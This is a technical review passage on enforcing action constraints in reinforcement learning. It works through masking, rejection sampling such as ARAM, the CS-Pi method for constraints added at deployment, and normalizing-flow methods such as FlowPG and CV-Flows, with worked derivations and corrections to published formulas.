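Their experiments used a small real-time strategy game in which the agent must harvest resources. The agent first selects a unit by choosing a map position, and usually only two positions hold a unit it can use. A random choice of position is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map and 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map. They trained the agent with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which limits how much each update can change the action probabilities.

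With masks, the agent reached a return of 40 on all four map sizes. With penalties for invalid actions, the best setting also reached 40 on the smallest map, but no setting averaged more than 1 on the larger maps. On the 10×10 map, the masked agent found its first reward after about 250 of 500,000 steps, while the quickest penalised agent took about 7,850. The shortcut earned similar or higher returns than correct masking, but its policy changed much more between updates. On the largest map, it took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking.

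### Actions that are rarely allowed

In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) suggest why training without masks goes badly. While the character walks down a corridor, trying to open a door achieves nothing, so each update lowers that action's probability. The same network weights also determine the action's probability next to a door, so by the time the character reaches one, it may hardly ever try to open it.

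They prove a bound for policies whose logits are linear in fixed features of the state. If an action starts with probability 1/n among n actions, then after T updates its probability in a state the agent has not yet visited is at most

e^(−K_T) / n

K_T adds up the effect of each update on that state. It grows with the learning rate and with how similar the new state's features are to those of the visited states. The bound applies only if the action is worse than some valid alternative in every visited state. With 43 actions, a K_T of 5.5 is enough to bring the probability below 1 in 10,000.

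Something like this happened in Craftax, a game with 43 actions in which the agent has to descend staircases. Without masks, the probability of descending while on a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. But the agents recovered, and the strongest network's final return was 43.9 without masks and 45.6 with them, so the masks mainly saved training time. Huang and Ontañón's penalised agents had only 500,000 steps, which may be why they never caught up.

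An agent trained with action masks may depend on them. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the masks after training, the return in Craftax dropped from 45.6 to −0.9. With masking, the network doesn't have to learn when an action is valid, and its internal features for valid and invalid states stayed highly correlated. Huang and Ontañón saw a milder decline, from 40 to 34 on their smallest map and to 17 on their largest.

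Zabounidis and colleagues propose training the network to predict which actions are valid, using the true masks as labels. The training loss gives more weight to errors that would change the policy more. With predicted masks instead of true ones, the agent scored 43.2, about the same as an agent that never had a mask. The predictions were 99% accurate, which doesn't guarantee that the agent samples only valid actions. If each of 43 labels independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about a third of states contain at least one wrong label.

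### Rejecting infeasible draws

A continuous policy has infinitely many possible actions, so an algorithm cannot list them and delete the forbidden ones. The simplest alternative is acceptance-rejection sampling, which draws actions from the unrestricted policy until one passes the feasibility test. The accepted actions follow the original distribution, restricted to C(s) and rescaled.

The expected number of draws is 1 divided by the probability that a draw is feasible. For torques drawn uniformly from the square, this is about 25 draws for the disc and 127 for the ring. A trained policy can need far fewer draws or far more. If both torques have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the mean is at the centre of the disc, 92% of draws are feasible. If the mean is at (0.6, 0), only about one in 20,000 is. An untrained network can easily start with a mean like this, and it can't learn from real experience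 until a draw is feasible.

Equality constraints need a margin here, as they do for the violation magnitude. In the bike-sharing tasks of Hung and colleagues, a total within 5 of the required 90 counts as feasible. Uniform draws between 0 and 40 for each of three stations fall within this margin about once in 14 tries. With a tolerance of half a bike, they would do so once in 142 tries.

### ARAM

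Hung and colleagues' method, ARAM, combines acceptance-rejection with a learning signal that moves the policy towards the feasible set. It builds on SAC and handles each step as follows:

1. The policy draws an action a from its unrestricted distribution.
2. A test reports whether a is in C(s).
3. If it is, the agent executes a. The algorithm stores the real transition with the reward pair [r, 0].
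4. If it is not, the agent executes nothing. The algorithm stores an imaginary transition in which the state stays the same and the reward pair is [0, −K], and the policy draws again.

In general, acceptance-rejection can use any target distribution f over the feasible actions. It accepts a feasible action a with probability f(a)/(Mπ(a)), where π is the policy and M is large enough to keep this ratio at or below 1. ARAM's default target is the policy itself, restricted to the feasible actions and rescaled. The ratio is then always 1, so ARAM accepts every feasible action and rejects all others.

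ARAM combines the two rewards using weights λ_r and λ_c that add up to 1. A feasible action earns λ_r·r and an infeasible one −λ_c·K. Hung and colleagues draw the weights at random during training rather than tuning them for each task. They feed the weights to the actor and the critic, so that one network learns a policy for every weighting. In tests they set λ_r to 0.9. On two running tasks, versions trained with a single fixed weighting did not achieve both a high return and a high share of feasible proposals. Varying K between 0.05 and 0.2 made little difference.

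Real and imaginary transitions go into separate replay buffers because early in training, the imaginary ones from rejected draws could far outnumber the real ones. The imaginary buffer initially supplies 20% of each training batch, and this share shrinks over time.

Hung and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the original constrained problem is also optimal in the augmented one, where infeasible actions are available but leave the state unchanged. This self-loop matters for the theory. Suppose a deterministic policy chooses an infeasible action in some state. The agent then stays there forever and receives a reward of −λ_c·K at every step, for a discounted total of −λ_c·K/(1 − γ). With λ_c = 0.1, K = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the total is −1. A feasible action earns at least 0, so even if the agent gets stuck right afterwards, the total is at least −0.99. Switching to the feasible action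 is therefore always an improvement.

The proof requires a non-empty feasible set in every state and rewards that are never negative. If every real step had a reward of −0.5, acting forever would be worth −45 with λ_r = 0.9, and the agent would do better by staying stuck at −1. Hung and colleagues assume rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. However, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best when episodes can end early, because the constant is added more times in longer episodes. The penalty's weight must also be positive, or a feasible action with no reward may be no better than an infeasible one.

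The two problems differ until the policy is optimal. A rejected draw takes no time in the real environment but uses a step in the augmented one. If half the draws are rejected, a discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to about 0.98 per real step. So even with K set to zero, the self-loop would discourage infeasible proposals wherever the agent expects positive rewards.

None of this guarantees that the current draw will succeed. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling loop could run indefinitely, especially early in training. The penalty makes this less likely only as the policy learns from it. In their tests, they add a projection step to ensure that every executed action is feasible. Their benchmark results confirm that ARAM makes projection rare, but a system that must act on time still needs projection or another fallback.

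### Masks for continuous actions

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extends masking to continuous actions in three ways, all of which require a convex feasible set. The ray mask, already described, shrinks the full action range towards the set's centre. The other two are the generator mask and the distributional mask.

The generator mask works when the set of allowed actions is a zonotope. A zonotope contains all points c + Gβ, where c is the centre, the columns of the matrix G are called generators, and each entry of β lies between −1 and 1. The policy chooses β, and the agent executes c + Gβ. Every such action is allowed, so the method needs one matrix multiplication and no solver. But different values of β can give the same action. For example, with generators (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), both β = (0, 0, 0) and β = (1, 1, −1) give the centre. The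 learning algorithm therefore has to use the probability of the executed action rather than that of β. The action is still normally distributed if β is.

The distributional mask comes closest to discrete masking. It sets the policy's density to zero outside the feasible set and rescales the rest:

π_C(a|s) = π(a|s) / Z(s) for a in C(s), where Z(s) is the probability that an unrestricted draw is feasible

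Stolz and colleagues draw from this distribution using a random walk called hit-and-run. The algorithm starts at a feasible point, picks a random direction, finds where the line through the point in that direction leaves the set, and draws a new point on the segment inside the set according to the policy's density. It repeats this N³ times for an action with N components, which is 8 times for two joints and 216 for six.

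The experiments compared the masks with PPO on four tasks, with ten seeds each. In the first, a point has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. In the next two, the agent balances a quadrotor, and the last is Walker2D, a two-legged robot with a cap on total power. "Replacement" swaps an infeasible action for a random feasible one. The table gives average returns after training.

| | Reaching a goal | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
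|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible share of the action range | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| PPO without a mask | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

On the quadrotor tasks, the masks ended up performing no better than random replacement, so most of the gain there probably comes from keeping infeasible actions out of the environment. Unmasked PPO scored near zero on Walker2D because an episode ended as soon as an action broke the power limit. Without the limit, PPO did slightly better than the ray mask in training, but almost all its actions exceeded that limit.

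Stolz and colleagues left the distributional mask out of the Walker2D comparison because it took about 170 times as long as unmasked PPO. The generator mask took 1.6 times as long and the ray mask 2.7 times.

### Why the rescaling factor matters

With the distributional mask, the log-probability of an executed action is log π(a|s) − log Z(s), where Z depends on the policy's parameters. For most sets of allowed actions, Z is an integral without a closed form. Stolz and colleagues could estimate it numerically but not differentiate it, so they simplified by treating it as a constant.

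A single joint shows the error this causes. Let the allowed torques lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and let the policy be a normal distribution with mean μ = 0.6 and standard deviation σ = 0.3. Only 8.7% of its draws are feasible, and those average m = 0.076. For a feasible torque a, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to μ is

(a − m)/σ² with Z included, and (a − μ)/σ² with Z treated as a constant

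Suppose a torque of 0.15 turns out better than expected. It is higher than the average executed torque, so the update should raise μ to make it more likely, and the correct gradient is +0.8. The shortcut gives −5.0, which lowers μ.

For PPO, part of this error averages out. The missing term is the same for every action in a given state, and PPO weights it by an estimate of how much better or worse than expected the action is. If these estimates were exact, they would average zero in each state and the error would average out. Real estimates are imperfect, so some bias and a lot of noise remain. PPO also uses the ratio of each action's probability under the new and old policies, and this ratio is wrong if Z has changed.

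Using the unrestricted density is a bigger problem for SAC because its entropy bonus uses the log-probability directly. In the example, the true entropy of the executed torques is −1.15, but SAC would estimate it at 1.29 because the unrestricted density is low at torques far from μ. If μ moved out to 0.8, the true entropy would fall to −1.28 while the estimate rose to 2.52, so the bonus would reward the policy for moving away from the feasible set.

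In their 2025 paper on truncated distributions, Stolz and colleagues replace the shortcut with better estimates. If the feasible set is a box and the action components are independent, Z and the entropy have exact formulas. For other convex sets, they compute both quantities for the largest box inside the set and the smallest box around it, and optionally combine the two estimates. With two action components, the inner box gets a weight of 75% and the outer box 25%. For the disc, the inner box has an area of 0.1 and the outer box 0.2, so the combined estimate is 0.125, compared with a true area of 0.157.

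The proposed method for non-convex sets like the ring is to cover the set with many small boxes, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of action components. The published entropy formula for this case omits the weights from its second sum. Splitting the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 in half should leave the entropy of a uniform distribution on it at −0.92, but the formula then gives −2.53. The benchmarks did not use this formula.

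To draw actions faster, Stolz and colleagues try acceptance-rejection up to 100 times and switch to hit-and-run if every attempt fails. With uniform proposals, all 100 attempts would fail 1.8% of the time on the disc and 45% of the time on the ring. Hit-and-run can't be used on the ring because it requires a convex set. In that case, they recommend a fixed fallback action, which biases the policy.

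SAC also needs the derivative of the drawn action with respect to the policy's parameters. The action is written as μ + σε, where ε is random noise restricted so that the action is feasible. The permitted range of ε shifts when μ changes. If this shift is ignored, the derivative with respect to μ is 1 in the single-joint example, although the average executed torque rises by only about 0.1 for each unit increase in μ.

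They tested the estimates with PPO and SAC on goal-reaching tasks in two and three dimensions and on a 2D quadrotor, with ten runs per algorithm. On both goal-reaching tasks, agents learned with the new estimates but struggled or failed to learn with the unrestricted log-probability and entropy. On the quadrotor, the exact formulas for boxes worked best with PPO and were among the best with SAC. The unrestricted values failed with boxes under both algorithms.

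The one exception was PPO with more general convex sets on the quadrotor, where the unrestricted values did slightly better than the approximations. The outer box gave the best returns on the goal-reaching tasks, even though it had the largest errors for Z in three or more dimensions in a separate accuracy test. Stolz and colleagues suspect that Z becomes numerically unstable when it is tiny, and that overestimating it avoids this. The experiments show that ignoring Z is often harmful, but they don't establish how accurate its estimate has to be.

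### Constraints set at deployment

Sometimes a constraint appears only after training, such as when somebody leaves a wine glass next to the drawer that a robot has to open. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) addresses this case for flow-matching policies, which turn random noise into a sequence of actions. The policies learned from demonstrations, not rewards, and CS-Pi leaves the trained network unchanged.

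Acceptance-rejection would keep the robot's behaviour close to the demonstrations, but it could take very long if most draws hit the glass. Projection is quick, but the nearest safe movement may miss the drawer handle. CS-Pi uses projection only to decide where to draw next:

1. Draw an action sequence from the policy.
2. Project it onto the safe set and measure the distance δ between the two.
3. If δ is within a small tolerance, execute the original draw.
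4. Otherwise, mix the projected sequence with fresh noise, run the policy from that partly noisy point to get a new draw, and return to step 2.

The mixture is n × projection + (1 − n) × noise, with n = k/(k + δ), where δ is the draw's distance from the safe set. For k = 10, a distance of 1 gives n = 0.91, so the next draw stays near the projection. A distance of 10 gives n = 0.5, which leaves the policy more freedom to take a different route, such as passing the glass on the other side. The method becomes acceptance-rejection as k approaches zero and projection as k grows very large. If no draw is safe after a fixed number of rounds, CS-Pi can project the last one and execute the result.

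In simulation, a robot arm had to take a cube from a shelf with obstacles that were absent from the demonstrations. CS-Pi completed 81% of 150 tasks without a collision, compared with 55% for projection and 35% for acceptance-rejection with up to 100 draws. CS-Pi evaluated the policy network 271 times per task, compared with 8,745 times for acceptance-rejection. Most of its advantage over projection came from reaching the cube more often. It still collided on 3% of tasks despite the final projection, presumably because the numerical solver does not always find a safe sequence.

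On a physical arm, CS-Pi succeeded in 11 of 20 trials and projection in 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The robot estimated the obstacles' positions from camera images once per trial, so an error in those estimates would shift the safe set. Bhattacharya and colleagues have no proof that the loop converges. They also note that CS-Pi checks only the current action sequence, which can be safe and still leave the arm with no safe way to continue.

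## Training a flow model from the violation signal

CS-Pi corrects a generative policy's actions after the network produces them. A designer can also train a generative network in advance so that nearly all its outputs are feasible, and then let the agent choose among those outputs. The actor outputs a latent action, a point in a simple space such as a square, and the trained network turns that point into torques. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar developed two such methods, FlowPG and CV-Flows, which both use a normalizing flow. FlowPG needs examples of feasible actions to train the flow, while CV-Flows needs only the violation magnitude CV.

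### How a normalizing flow works

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network. It maps every latent point â to one action a = f(â, s), and running it in reverse gives the latent point for any action. If the latent points come from a base distribution with density q̂, the density of the resulting actions is

log q(a|s) = log q̂(â) − log|det J(â, s)|

J is the Jacobian of the flow, and its determinant measures how much the map enlarges or shrinks a small region around â. For a single torque, a uniform base distribution on [−1, 1] has a density of 0.5. The map a = 0.2â shrinks lengths to a fifth, so the density of the actions is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.

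FlowPG uses a design named RealNVP, in which the determinant and the inverse are both cheap to compute. Each layer leaves some components unchanged, then shifts and rescales the rest. With two components, a layer computes

x1 = z1 and x2 = (z2 − t(z1, s))·exp(−k(z1, s))

The functions t and k are ordinary neural networks, which don't have to be invertible. Because z1 equals x1, the reverse step can compute t and k and then solve for z2. The determinant is exp(−k).

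In the disc example, the second torque may lie between −0.2 and 0.2 if the first is 0.1, and between −0.1 and 0.1 if the first is 0.2. A layer with t = 0 and exp(−k) equal to half the width of that range would map [−1, 1] exactly onto the allowed second torques. Other layers have to bring the first torque into its own range, and FlowPG stacks six layers in total. Since t and k also depend on the state, one network can represent a different feasible set in every state.

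### FlowPG and its feasible samples

*FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) trains the flow by maximum likelihood. It runs feasible actions backwards through the network and adjusts the weights to raise log q(a|s) for those actions. This requires many examples spread evenly over the feasible set.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generated the examples for the robot tasks by simulating a particle moving through the action space. The particle's potential energy is zero in the feasible set and infinite outside, so it can't leave. This produced a million feasible samples in at most five minutes. Rejection sampling needs about 25 draws per feasible action on the disc and about 21 on HalfCheetah, which slows it only modestly when each draw requires just a quick test.

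Valid actions are much harder to find by random sampling in the bike-sharing task. With 150 bikes and five stations that hold up to 35 each, 23,751 of the about 78 billion combinations of five numbers from 0 to 150 are valid allocations, or about one in 3.3 million. Brahmanage and colleagues wrote each number in binary and compiled the constraints into a decision diagram that represents exactly the valid allocations, so every sample from it is valid.

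They also had to replace the Gaussian base distribution with a uniform one on [−1, 1] for each component, slightly smoothed so that its density is differentiable. With the Gaussian, the feasible actions ended up near the centre of the latent space, and points several standard deviations away often mapped to infeasible actions. DDPG's actor can output such points as easily as any others, so they gave it a final tanh layer to keep its output within the uniform base's range.

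The trained flows were evaluated on accuracy and recall. Accuracy is the share of latent samples that the flow maps to feasible actions. Recall is the share of feasible actions whose latent point lies inside the latent range.

| Task | Accuracy | Recall | Training time of the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm (disc) | 99.98% | 97.85% | 10 minutes |
| HalfCheetah | 97.25% | 78.01% | 120 minutes |
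| Hopper | 87.89% | 81.61% | 60 minutes |
| Walker2D | 86.58% | 83.58% | 120 minutes |
| Bike sharing | 85.56% | 82.35% | 60 minutes |

On HalfCheetah, the actor can't reach 22% of the feasible actions from inside the latent range. Projecting infeasible outputs recovers few of these actions, since projection leads only to the edge of the feasible set. On the disc, two other generative models were less accurate, a Wasserstein GAN at 98% and a variational autoencoder at 83%, and plots showed that both left parts of the disc uncovered.

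FlowPG updates the actor with the same chain-rule product used for a projection layer, but with the flow's Jacobian in place of the projection's. Because the flow is invertible, it doesn't remove any direction of the critic's gradient. The actor's tanh layer can still shrink the gradient, since its slope is about 0.01 when its input is 3.

If the flow's output is infeasible, a solver projects it before the agent executes it. The critic learns from the executed action, while the actor's update ignores the projection. Kasaura and colleagues describe this mismatch in an earlier baseline, but it does less harm when the infeasible outputs are few and close to the feasible set. In bike sharing, most infeasible outputs were within a distance of one bike from that set.

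### The target density and the loss

CV-Flows needs no feasible samples. Brahmanage and colleagues instead describe the distribution they want with a formula. They give each action the weight

p̃(a|s) = exp(−λ·CV(a, s))

Every feasible action has a CV of zero, so its weight is 1. Outside the feasible set, the weight falls exponentially as the CV grows, at a rate set by λ, which is 1,000 in all the paper's experiments. On the disc, an action with a CV of 0.001 gets 37% of the weight of a feasible action, and one with a CV of 0.01 gets 0.005%. Dividing each weight by M(s), the integral of the weights over all actions, gives a probability density, p(a|s) = p̃(a|s)/M(s), which is uniform over the feasible set and drops steeply at the edge.

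The printed formula for CV has a stray vertical bar after ε in the term for equality constraints. Taking the absolute value of |h| − ε would give a violation of ε to an action that satisfies the equality exactly. The intended term is max(|h| − ε, 0).

Training brings the flow's density q close to p by minimising the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q is from p:

KL(q‖p) = E[ log q(a|s) − log p(a|s) ], with a drawn from the flow

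The average runs over actions that the flow itself generates, so it requires no samples from the feasible set. FlowPG's likelihood training corresponds to the forward divergence, which averages over feasible samples instead. Inserting the formulas for q and p gives

KL(q‖p) = E[ log q̂(â) − log|det J(â, s)| + λ·CV(f(â, s), s) + log M(s) ]

Two of these four terms don't depend on the flow's weights. The base distribution is fixed, so the average of log q̂(â) is fixed too. M(s) is an integral over all actions, which would be hard to compute, but it depends only on the constraints. Its logarithm therefore shifts the loss without affecting the gradient. As *Estimating Complex Densities using Two-Stage Normalizing Flows* (2026) explains, this makes the reverse divergence usable for any target density known up to a constant factor. Averaging the remaining terms over states gives the loss

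E[ λ·CV(f(â, s), s) − log|det J(â, s)| ]

The first term moves infeasible outputs towards the feasible set and has no effect on feasible ones. A flow could minimize this term alone by mapping every latent point to almost the same feasible torque. The second term prevents this because it grows without bound as the determinant approaches zero. Without the first term, it would make the flow spread its outputs ever more widely. Together, the two terms make the flow spread its outputs until they reach the boundary of the feasible set.

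Each training step draws a batch of latent points and a batch of states, computes this loss and updates the flow. The designer only has to sample the state features that appear in the constraint. On the Hopper, these include the joints' angular velocities, drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. HalfCheetah's velocities have no such bounds, so Brahmanage and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian and estimated its spread by running an unconstrained agent. On a real robot, that run could break the limits the flow is meant to enforce, although the researchers note that another policy could supply the states.

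### A worked case with one torque

The loss has an exact solution in a simple case. Suppose a torque must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the base is uniform on [−1, 1], and the flow can only rescale, so that a = σâ. The ideal value of σ would be 0.5. For a larger σ, the outputs are uniform between −σ and σ, and the average violation is

E[CV] = (1/σ) ∫ (a − 0.5) da from 0.5 to σ = (σ − 0.5)² / (2σ)

The determinant is σ, so the loss is

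λ(σ − 0.5)² / (2σ) − log σ

Setting its derivative to zero gives σ² − 2σ/λ − 0.25 = 0, and therefore

σ = 1/λ + √(1/λ² + 0.25)

| λ | Best σ | Share of infeasible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.610 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.510 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.2% |

The best σ is above 0.5 for every finite λ. When σ is just above 0.5, the average violation grows with the square of the excess, while the reward for spreading out grows in proportion to the excess. A small enough excess therefore always lowers the loss. For the same reason, a squared penalty never quite keeps an agent within its limit.

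A more flexible flow wouldn't help much, because even one that matched the target density perfectly would produce infeasible outputs 17% of the time at λ = 10 and 0.2% of the time at λ = 1,000. With six independent torques under the same limits, the share at λ = 1,000 would be 1.2%. Brahmanage and colleagues therefore keep a final projection for the remaining infeasible outputs.

### Running SAC in the latent space

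After training the flow, Brahmanage and colleagues freeze its weights and combine it with SAC. They now use a standard Gaussian as the base distribution. At each step:

1. The actor draws a latent action â, and the algorithm clips each component to lie between −3 and 3.
2. The flow maps â to an environment action a.
3. If a is infeasible, a solver projects it onto the feasible set.
4. The environment executes the result. The replay buffer stores the state, the latent action â, the reward and the next state.

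The critic learns Q(s, â), the value of a latent action, because the buffer doesn't store the executed action. In Markgraf and colleagues' terms, the flow and the projection are both part of the environment. Actor and critic updates don't run the flow or differentiate through it, whereas FlowPG's updates do both. Projection still causes aliasing, but only for latent actions that the flow maps outside the feasible set.

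Clipping keeps the latent actions in the region where the flow had enough training. A standard Gaussian puts 99.7% of its draws between −3 and 3, so very few training points fell outside that range.

### The entropy correction

SAC's bonus for randomness needs the log-probability of the environment action. If μ(â|s) is the actor's density in the latent space and π(a|s) the resulting density of torques, the change-of-variables formula gives

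log π(a|s) = log μ(â|s) − log|det J(â, s)|

Computing the determinant would require running the flow in every update. Brahmanage and colleagues avoid this by using what training has already achieved. A well-trained flow turns Gaussian noise into an approximately uniform distribution over the feasible set, so

log p(a|s) ≈ log q̂(â) − log|det J(â, s)|

The left side is the same for every feasible action in a given state. Subtracting this equation from the one above removes the determinant:

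log π(a|s) ≈ log μ(â|s) − log q̂(â) + log p(a|s)

For a standard Gaussian with d components, −log q̂(â) equals ‖â‖²/2 + (d/2)·log 2π. Collecting everything that doesn't depend on the action into K(s) leaves

log π(a|s) ≈ log μ(â|s) + ‖â‖²/2 + K(s)

The extra term ‖â‖²/2 stops the bonus from always favouring a wider actor distribution. Suppose the latent action has one component and the actor's distribution is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ. Apart from constants, SAC then minimises −log σ + (m² + σ²)/2, weighted against the expected return. This expression is smallest at m = 0 and σ = 1, where the actor matches the flow's base distribution and the torques are spread evenly over the feasible set. Without the extra term, only −log σ remains, which keeps falling as σ grows. At m = 0 and σ = 3, clipping would move 32% of the latent actions to −3 or 3.

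FlowPG had to abandon a Gaussian base, but one works here, probably because the correction penalises latent actions far from the centre. FlowPG's Gaussian flows often mapped those latent actions to infeasible actions.

The printed loss for the critic has a misplaced parenthesis that puts ‖â′‖²/2 inside the logarithm. Here s′ is the next state and â′ the latent action drawn there. The critic's target should be

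r + γ( Q(s′, â′) − α( log μ(â′|s′) + ‖â′‖²/2 ) )

where α is the weight of the entropy bonus. The difference shows when the actor's distribution is the standard Gaussian itself, because all feasible actions are then about equally likely and the bonus should be the same for each. With one component, the correct expression is −0.92 at both â′ = 1 and â′ = 2. The printed one gives −0.30 at the first and 0.72 at the second.

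Brahmanage and colleagues drop K(s) from both losses because it is constant across feasible actions. This has no effect in the actor's loss, but it changes the critic's target, where K depends on the next state and therefore can vary with the action taken. Standard SAC would give the agent an extra bonus for reaching states with large feasible sets, because they permit more randomness. Without K(s), the agent is only penalised for departing from an even spread over each state's feasible set. This is a slightly different objective, though it may well be preferable.

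In an ablation, removing ‖â‖²/2 from both losses made the agent struggle to learn in every environment. It also made the agent propose more infeasible actions in all but one, the Hopper task that limits the sum of max(w_i a_i, 0). One would expect both effects if the bonus pushes latent actions outwards without limit.

### Accuracy and recall of the learned maps

Brahmanage and colleagues also compared CV-Flows with flows trained on feasible samples, using accuracy, recall and the F1-score, which combines the first two. CV-Flows had higher accuracy and a higher F1-score, but the researchers don't claim that its recall was higher.

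Both kinds of flow had a uniform base in this test. With a Gaussian base, every action has a latent point in the infinite latent space, so recall would be 100% even for a poor flow. The comparison therefore doesn't measure the coverage of the Gaussian flows combined with SAC. Counting the feasible actions whose latent points lie within the clipping range of −3 to 3 could measure it.

A flow with poor recall may look excellent during reinforcement learning. If it covers only half of the feasible set, it can still have near-perfect accuracy, and the agent will rarely propose an infeasible action. The only visible effect of missing the other half is a lower return, and this occurs only if the best actions were in that half.

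### The scale of the constraints

Since CV depends on how the designer scales a constraint, the same λ can be strict or lenient. On the disc with λ = 1,000, 2% of the target density's probability lies outside the feasible set. Dividing both sides of the constraint by 100 has the same effect as reducing λ to 10, which raises that share to 67%.

Constraints with different scales can also be enforced unequally. One Hopper task limits the sum of w_i a_i to 10 and the sum of a_i² sin²θ_i to 0.1, where θ_i is a joint angle. Exceeding the first limit by 1% adds 0.1 to CV and divides the target density by e¹⁰⁰, while exceeding the second by 1% adds 0.001 and divides the density by only e, or about 2.7. Most of the flow's infeasible outputs are therefore likely to break the second limit. Dividing each constraint's violation by its limit before summing would penalize a 1% excess equally in both.

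The size of the feasible set matters too. The ring has a second edge and a fifth of the disc's area, and at λ = 1,000, 17% of the target's probability lies outside it. Yet during training with SAC, Brahmanage and colleagues measured a proposal violation rate of 0.01% on the ring and 1.70% on the disc. The policy may have learned to use latent actions that map to points midway between the ring's edges, or their code may scale the constraint differently from the printed formula.

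### Separate regions

Flows trained with the reverse KL divergence tend to miss parts of the target distribution. *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule* (2025) attributes this to the loss weighting each region by the flow's own density. A region the flow never visits adds almost nothing to the loss, while any density the flow places outside the target increases the loss greatly.

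Suppose a torque a must satisfy 0.4 ≤ |a| ≤ 0.6, which allows two separate intervals. With a uniform base distribution on [−1, 1], the CV-Flows loss takes the following values.

| Map | Loss at λ = 1,000 | Loss at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers only the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Stretches evenly from −0.6 to 0.6, including the gap | 133.8 | 0.64 |
| Covers both intervals and jumps over the gap | 1.61 | 1.61 |

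At λ = 1,000, the jump is best, but a flow is continuous and has to pass through the gap. The steeper its slope there, the fewer latent points land in the gap. With a slope of 50, only 0.8% land there, but the loss is still 3.16. Covering both intervals is better than covering one only if the slope exceeds about 110, more than 500 times the slope inside the intervals. A flow that starts smooth is therefore likely to settle on one interval and lose half the feasible actions.

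A larger network doesn't necessarily prevent mode collapse. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) reports 200 runs per setting of RealNVP flows on a target with two separate peaks. Without annealing, which starts with a flattened version of the target and gradually sharpens it, the flows always collapsed, however expressive they were. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) calls annealing a natural remedy and also mentions adding a likelihood term based on samples taken near each peak.

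CV-Flows could use annealing easily, because a small λ flattens its target density. In the example above, a flow that stretches over both intervals has a lower loss than one that covers a single interval as long as λ is below about 13. Training could start with λ in that range and raise it gradually, so that the flow steepens over the gap. Brahmanage and colleagues kept λ at 1,000 in all their experiments, and none of their action constraints was designed to produce separate regions.

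FlowPG's forward divergence penalises the flow for missing any region that the training samples cover. But a region without samples doesn't affect training, as *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) points out. FlowPG's sampler starts its particle at the origin, and if a wide infeasible gap divides the feasible set, the particle may never cross it.

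### The hole in the ring

The ring is a single region, but a flow can't match it exactly either, because neither a square nor a plane has a hole and a continuous map with a continuous inverse can't create one. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) proves that a flow can approximate a target of a different topology only if the map or its inverse becomes arbitrarily steep somewhere. *Variations and Relaxations of Normalizing Flows* (2023) describes how, in practice, such flows blur sharp boundaries and place some density outside the target.

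The flow can still cover almost all of the ring by bending the latent square into a C shape whose ends nearly touch. If the gap leaves out 1% of the ring, the loss rises by only 0.01, and no output has to land in the hole. So the topology doesn't rule out the very low violation rate that Brahmanage and colleagues measured.

The cut may still make learning harder. Torques on either side of it are almost identical, but their latent actions lie at opposite ends of the latent space. If the best torque is just across the cut from the current one, the actor's output has to move all the way round the ring to reach it, possibly through torques with much lower returns. The ring's narrowness is another difficulty. *Normalizing flow sampling with Langevin dynamics in the latent space* (2023) notes that a flow's Jacobian can become extreme even on connected targets if parts of them are very thin.

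### Learning the map from a yes/no test

CV-Flows needs a violation signal with a gradient, so it can't learn from a yes/no flag, which may be all a collision checker provides. Requiring whole numbers, such as for bikes, causes the same problem because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

In *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions*, Theile, Bernardini and colleagues (2023) train a latent-to-action network using only a flag that marks whether an action is feasible. The network isn't a flow and needn't be invertible, so they estimate its density from samples. For each state, the network generates a batch of actions. The algorithm adds random noise to them, tests the noisy copies for feasibility, and estimates how densely the network's actions surround each copy. The update then moves the actions towards feasible copies with few actions nearby and away from copies that are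 infeasible or crowded. Its gradient passes through the density estimate, so the flag needn't be differentiable.

On feasible sets made of three random discs or rings, networks trained with the reverse KL divergence tended to cover only one shape, even when the shapes overlapped. Networks trained with the forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence covered far more. Jensen-Shannon, which penalises errors in both directions, also led to fewer infeasible actions than forward KL. The network can cover a ring without cutting it because two latent points may map to the same action. Separate regions are still difficult because a continuous network has to cross the gaps between them. In a path-planning example, 254 of 256 generated paths were feasible on two of the three maps. The network generated more infeasible paths on the third map, which had four small, widely separated regions.

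Reverse KL did less badly in a simulated grasping task, where an H-shaped object can be gripped in five separate ways. A balanced network would choose each grip 20% of the time. The least frequent grip got 9.7% of the attempts with Jensen-Shannon, 9.3% with forward KL and 5.6% with reverse KL, so none of the three missed a grip. Theile and colleagues had expected reverse KL to do worse. The feasibility test in this task was itself a network that was still learning, and they suspect that its early, blurred estimates let the generator cover all five regions before gaps appeared between them. If so, the blurred estimates had much the same effect as annealing.

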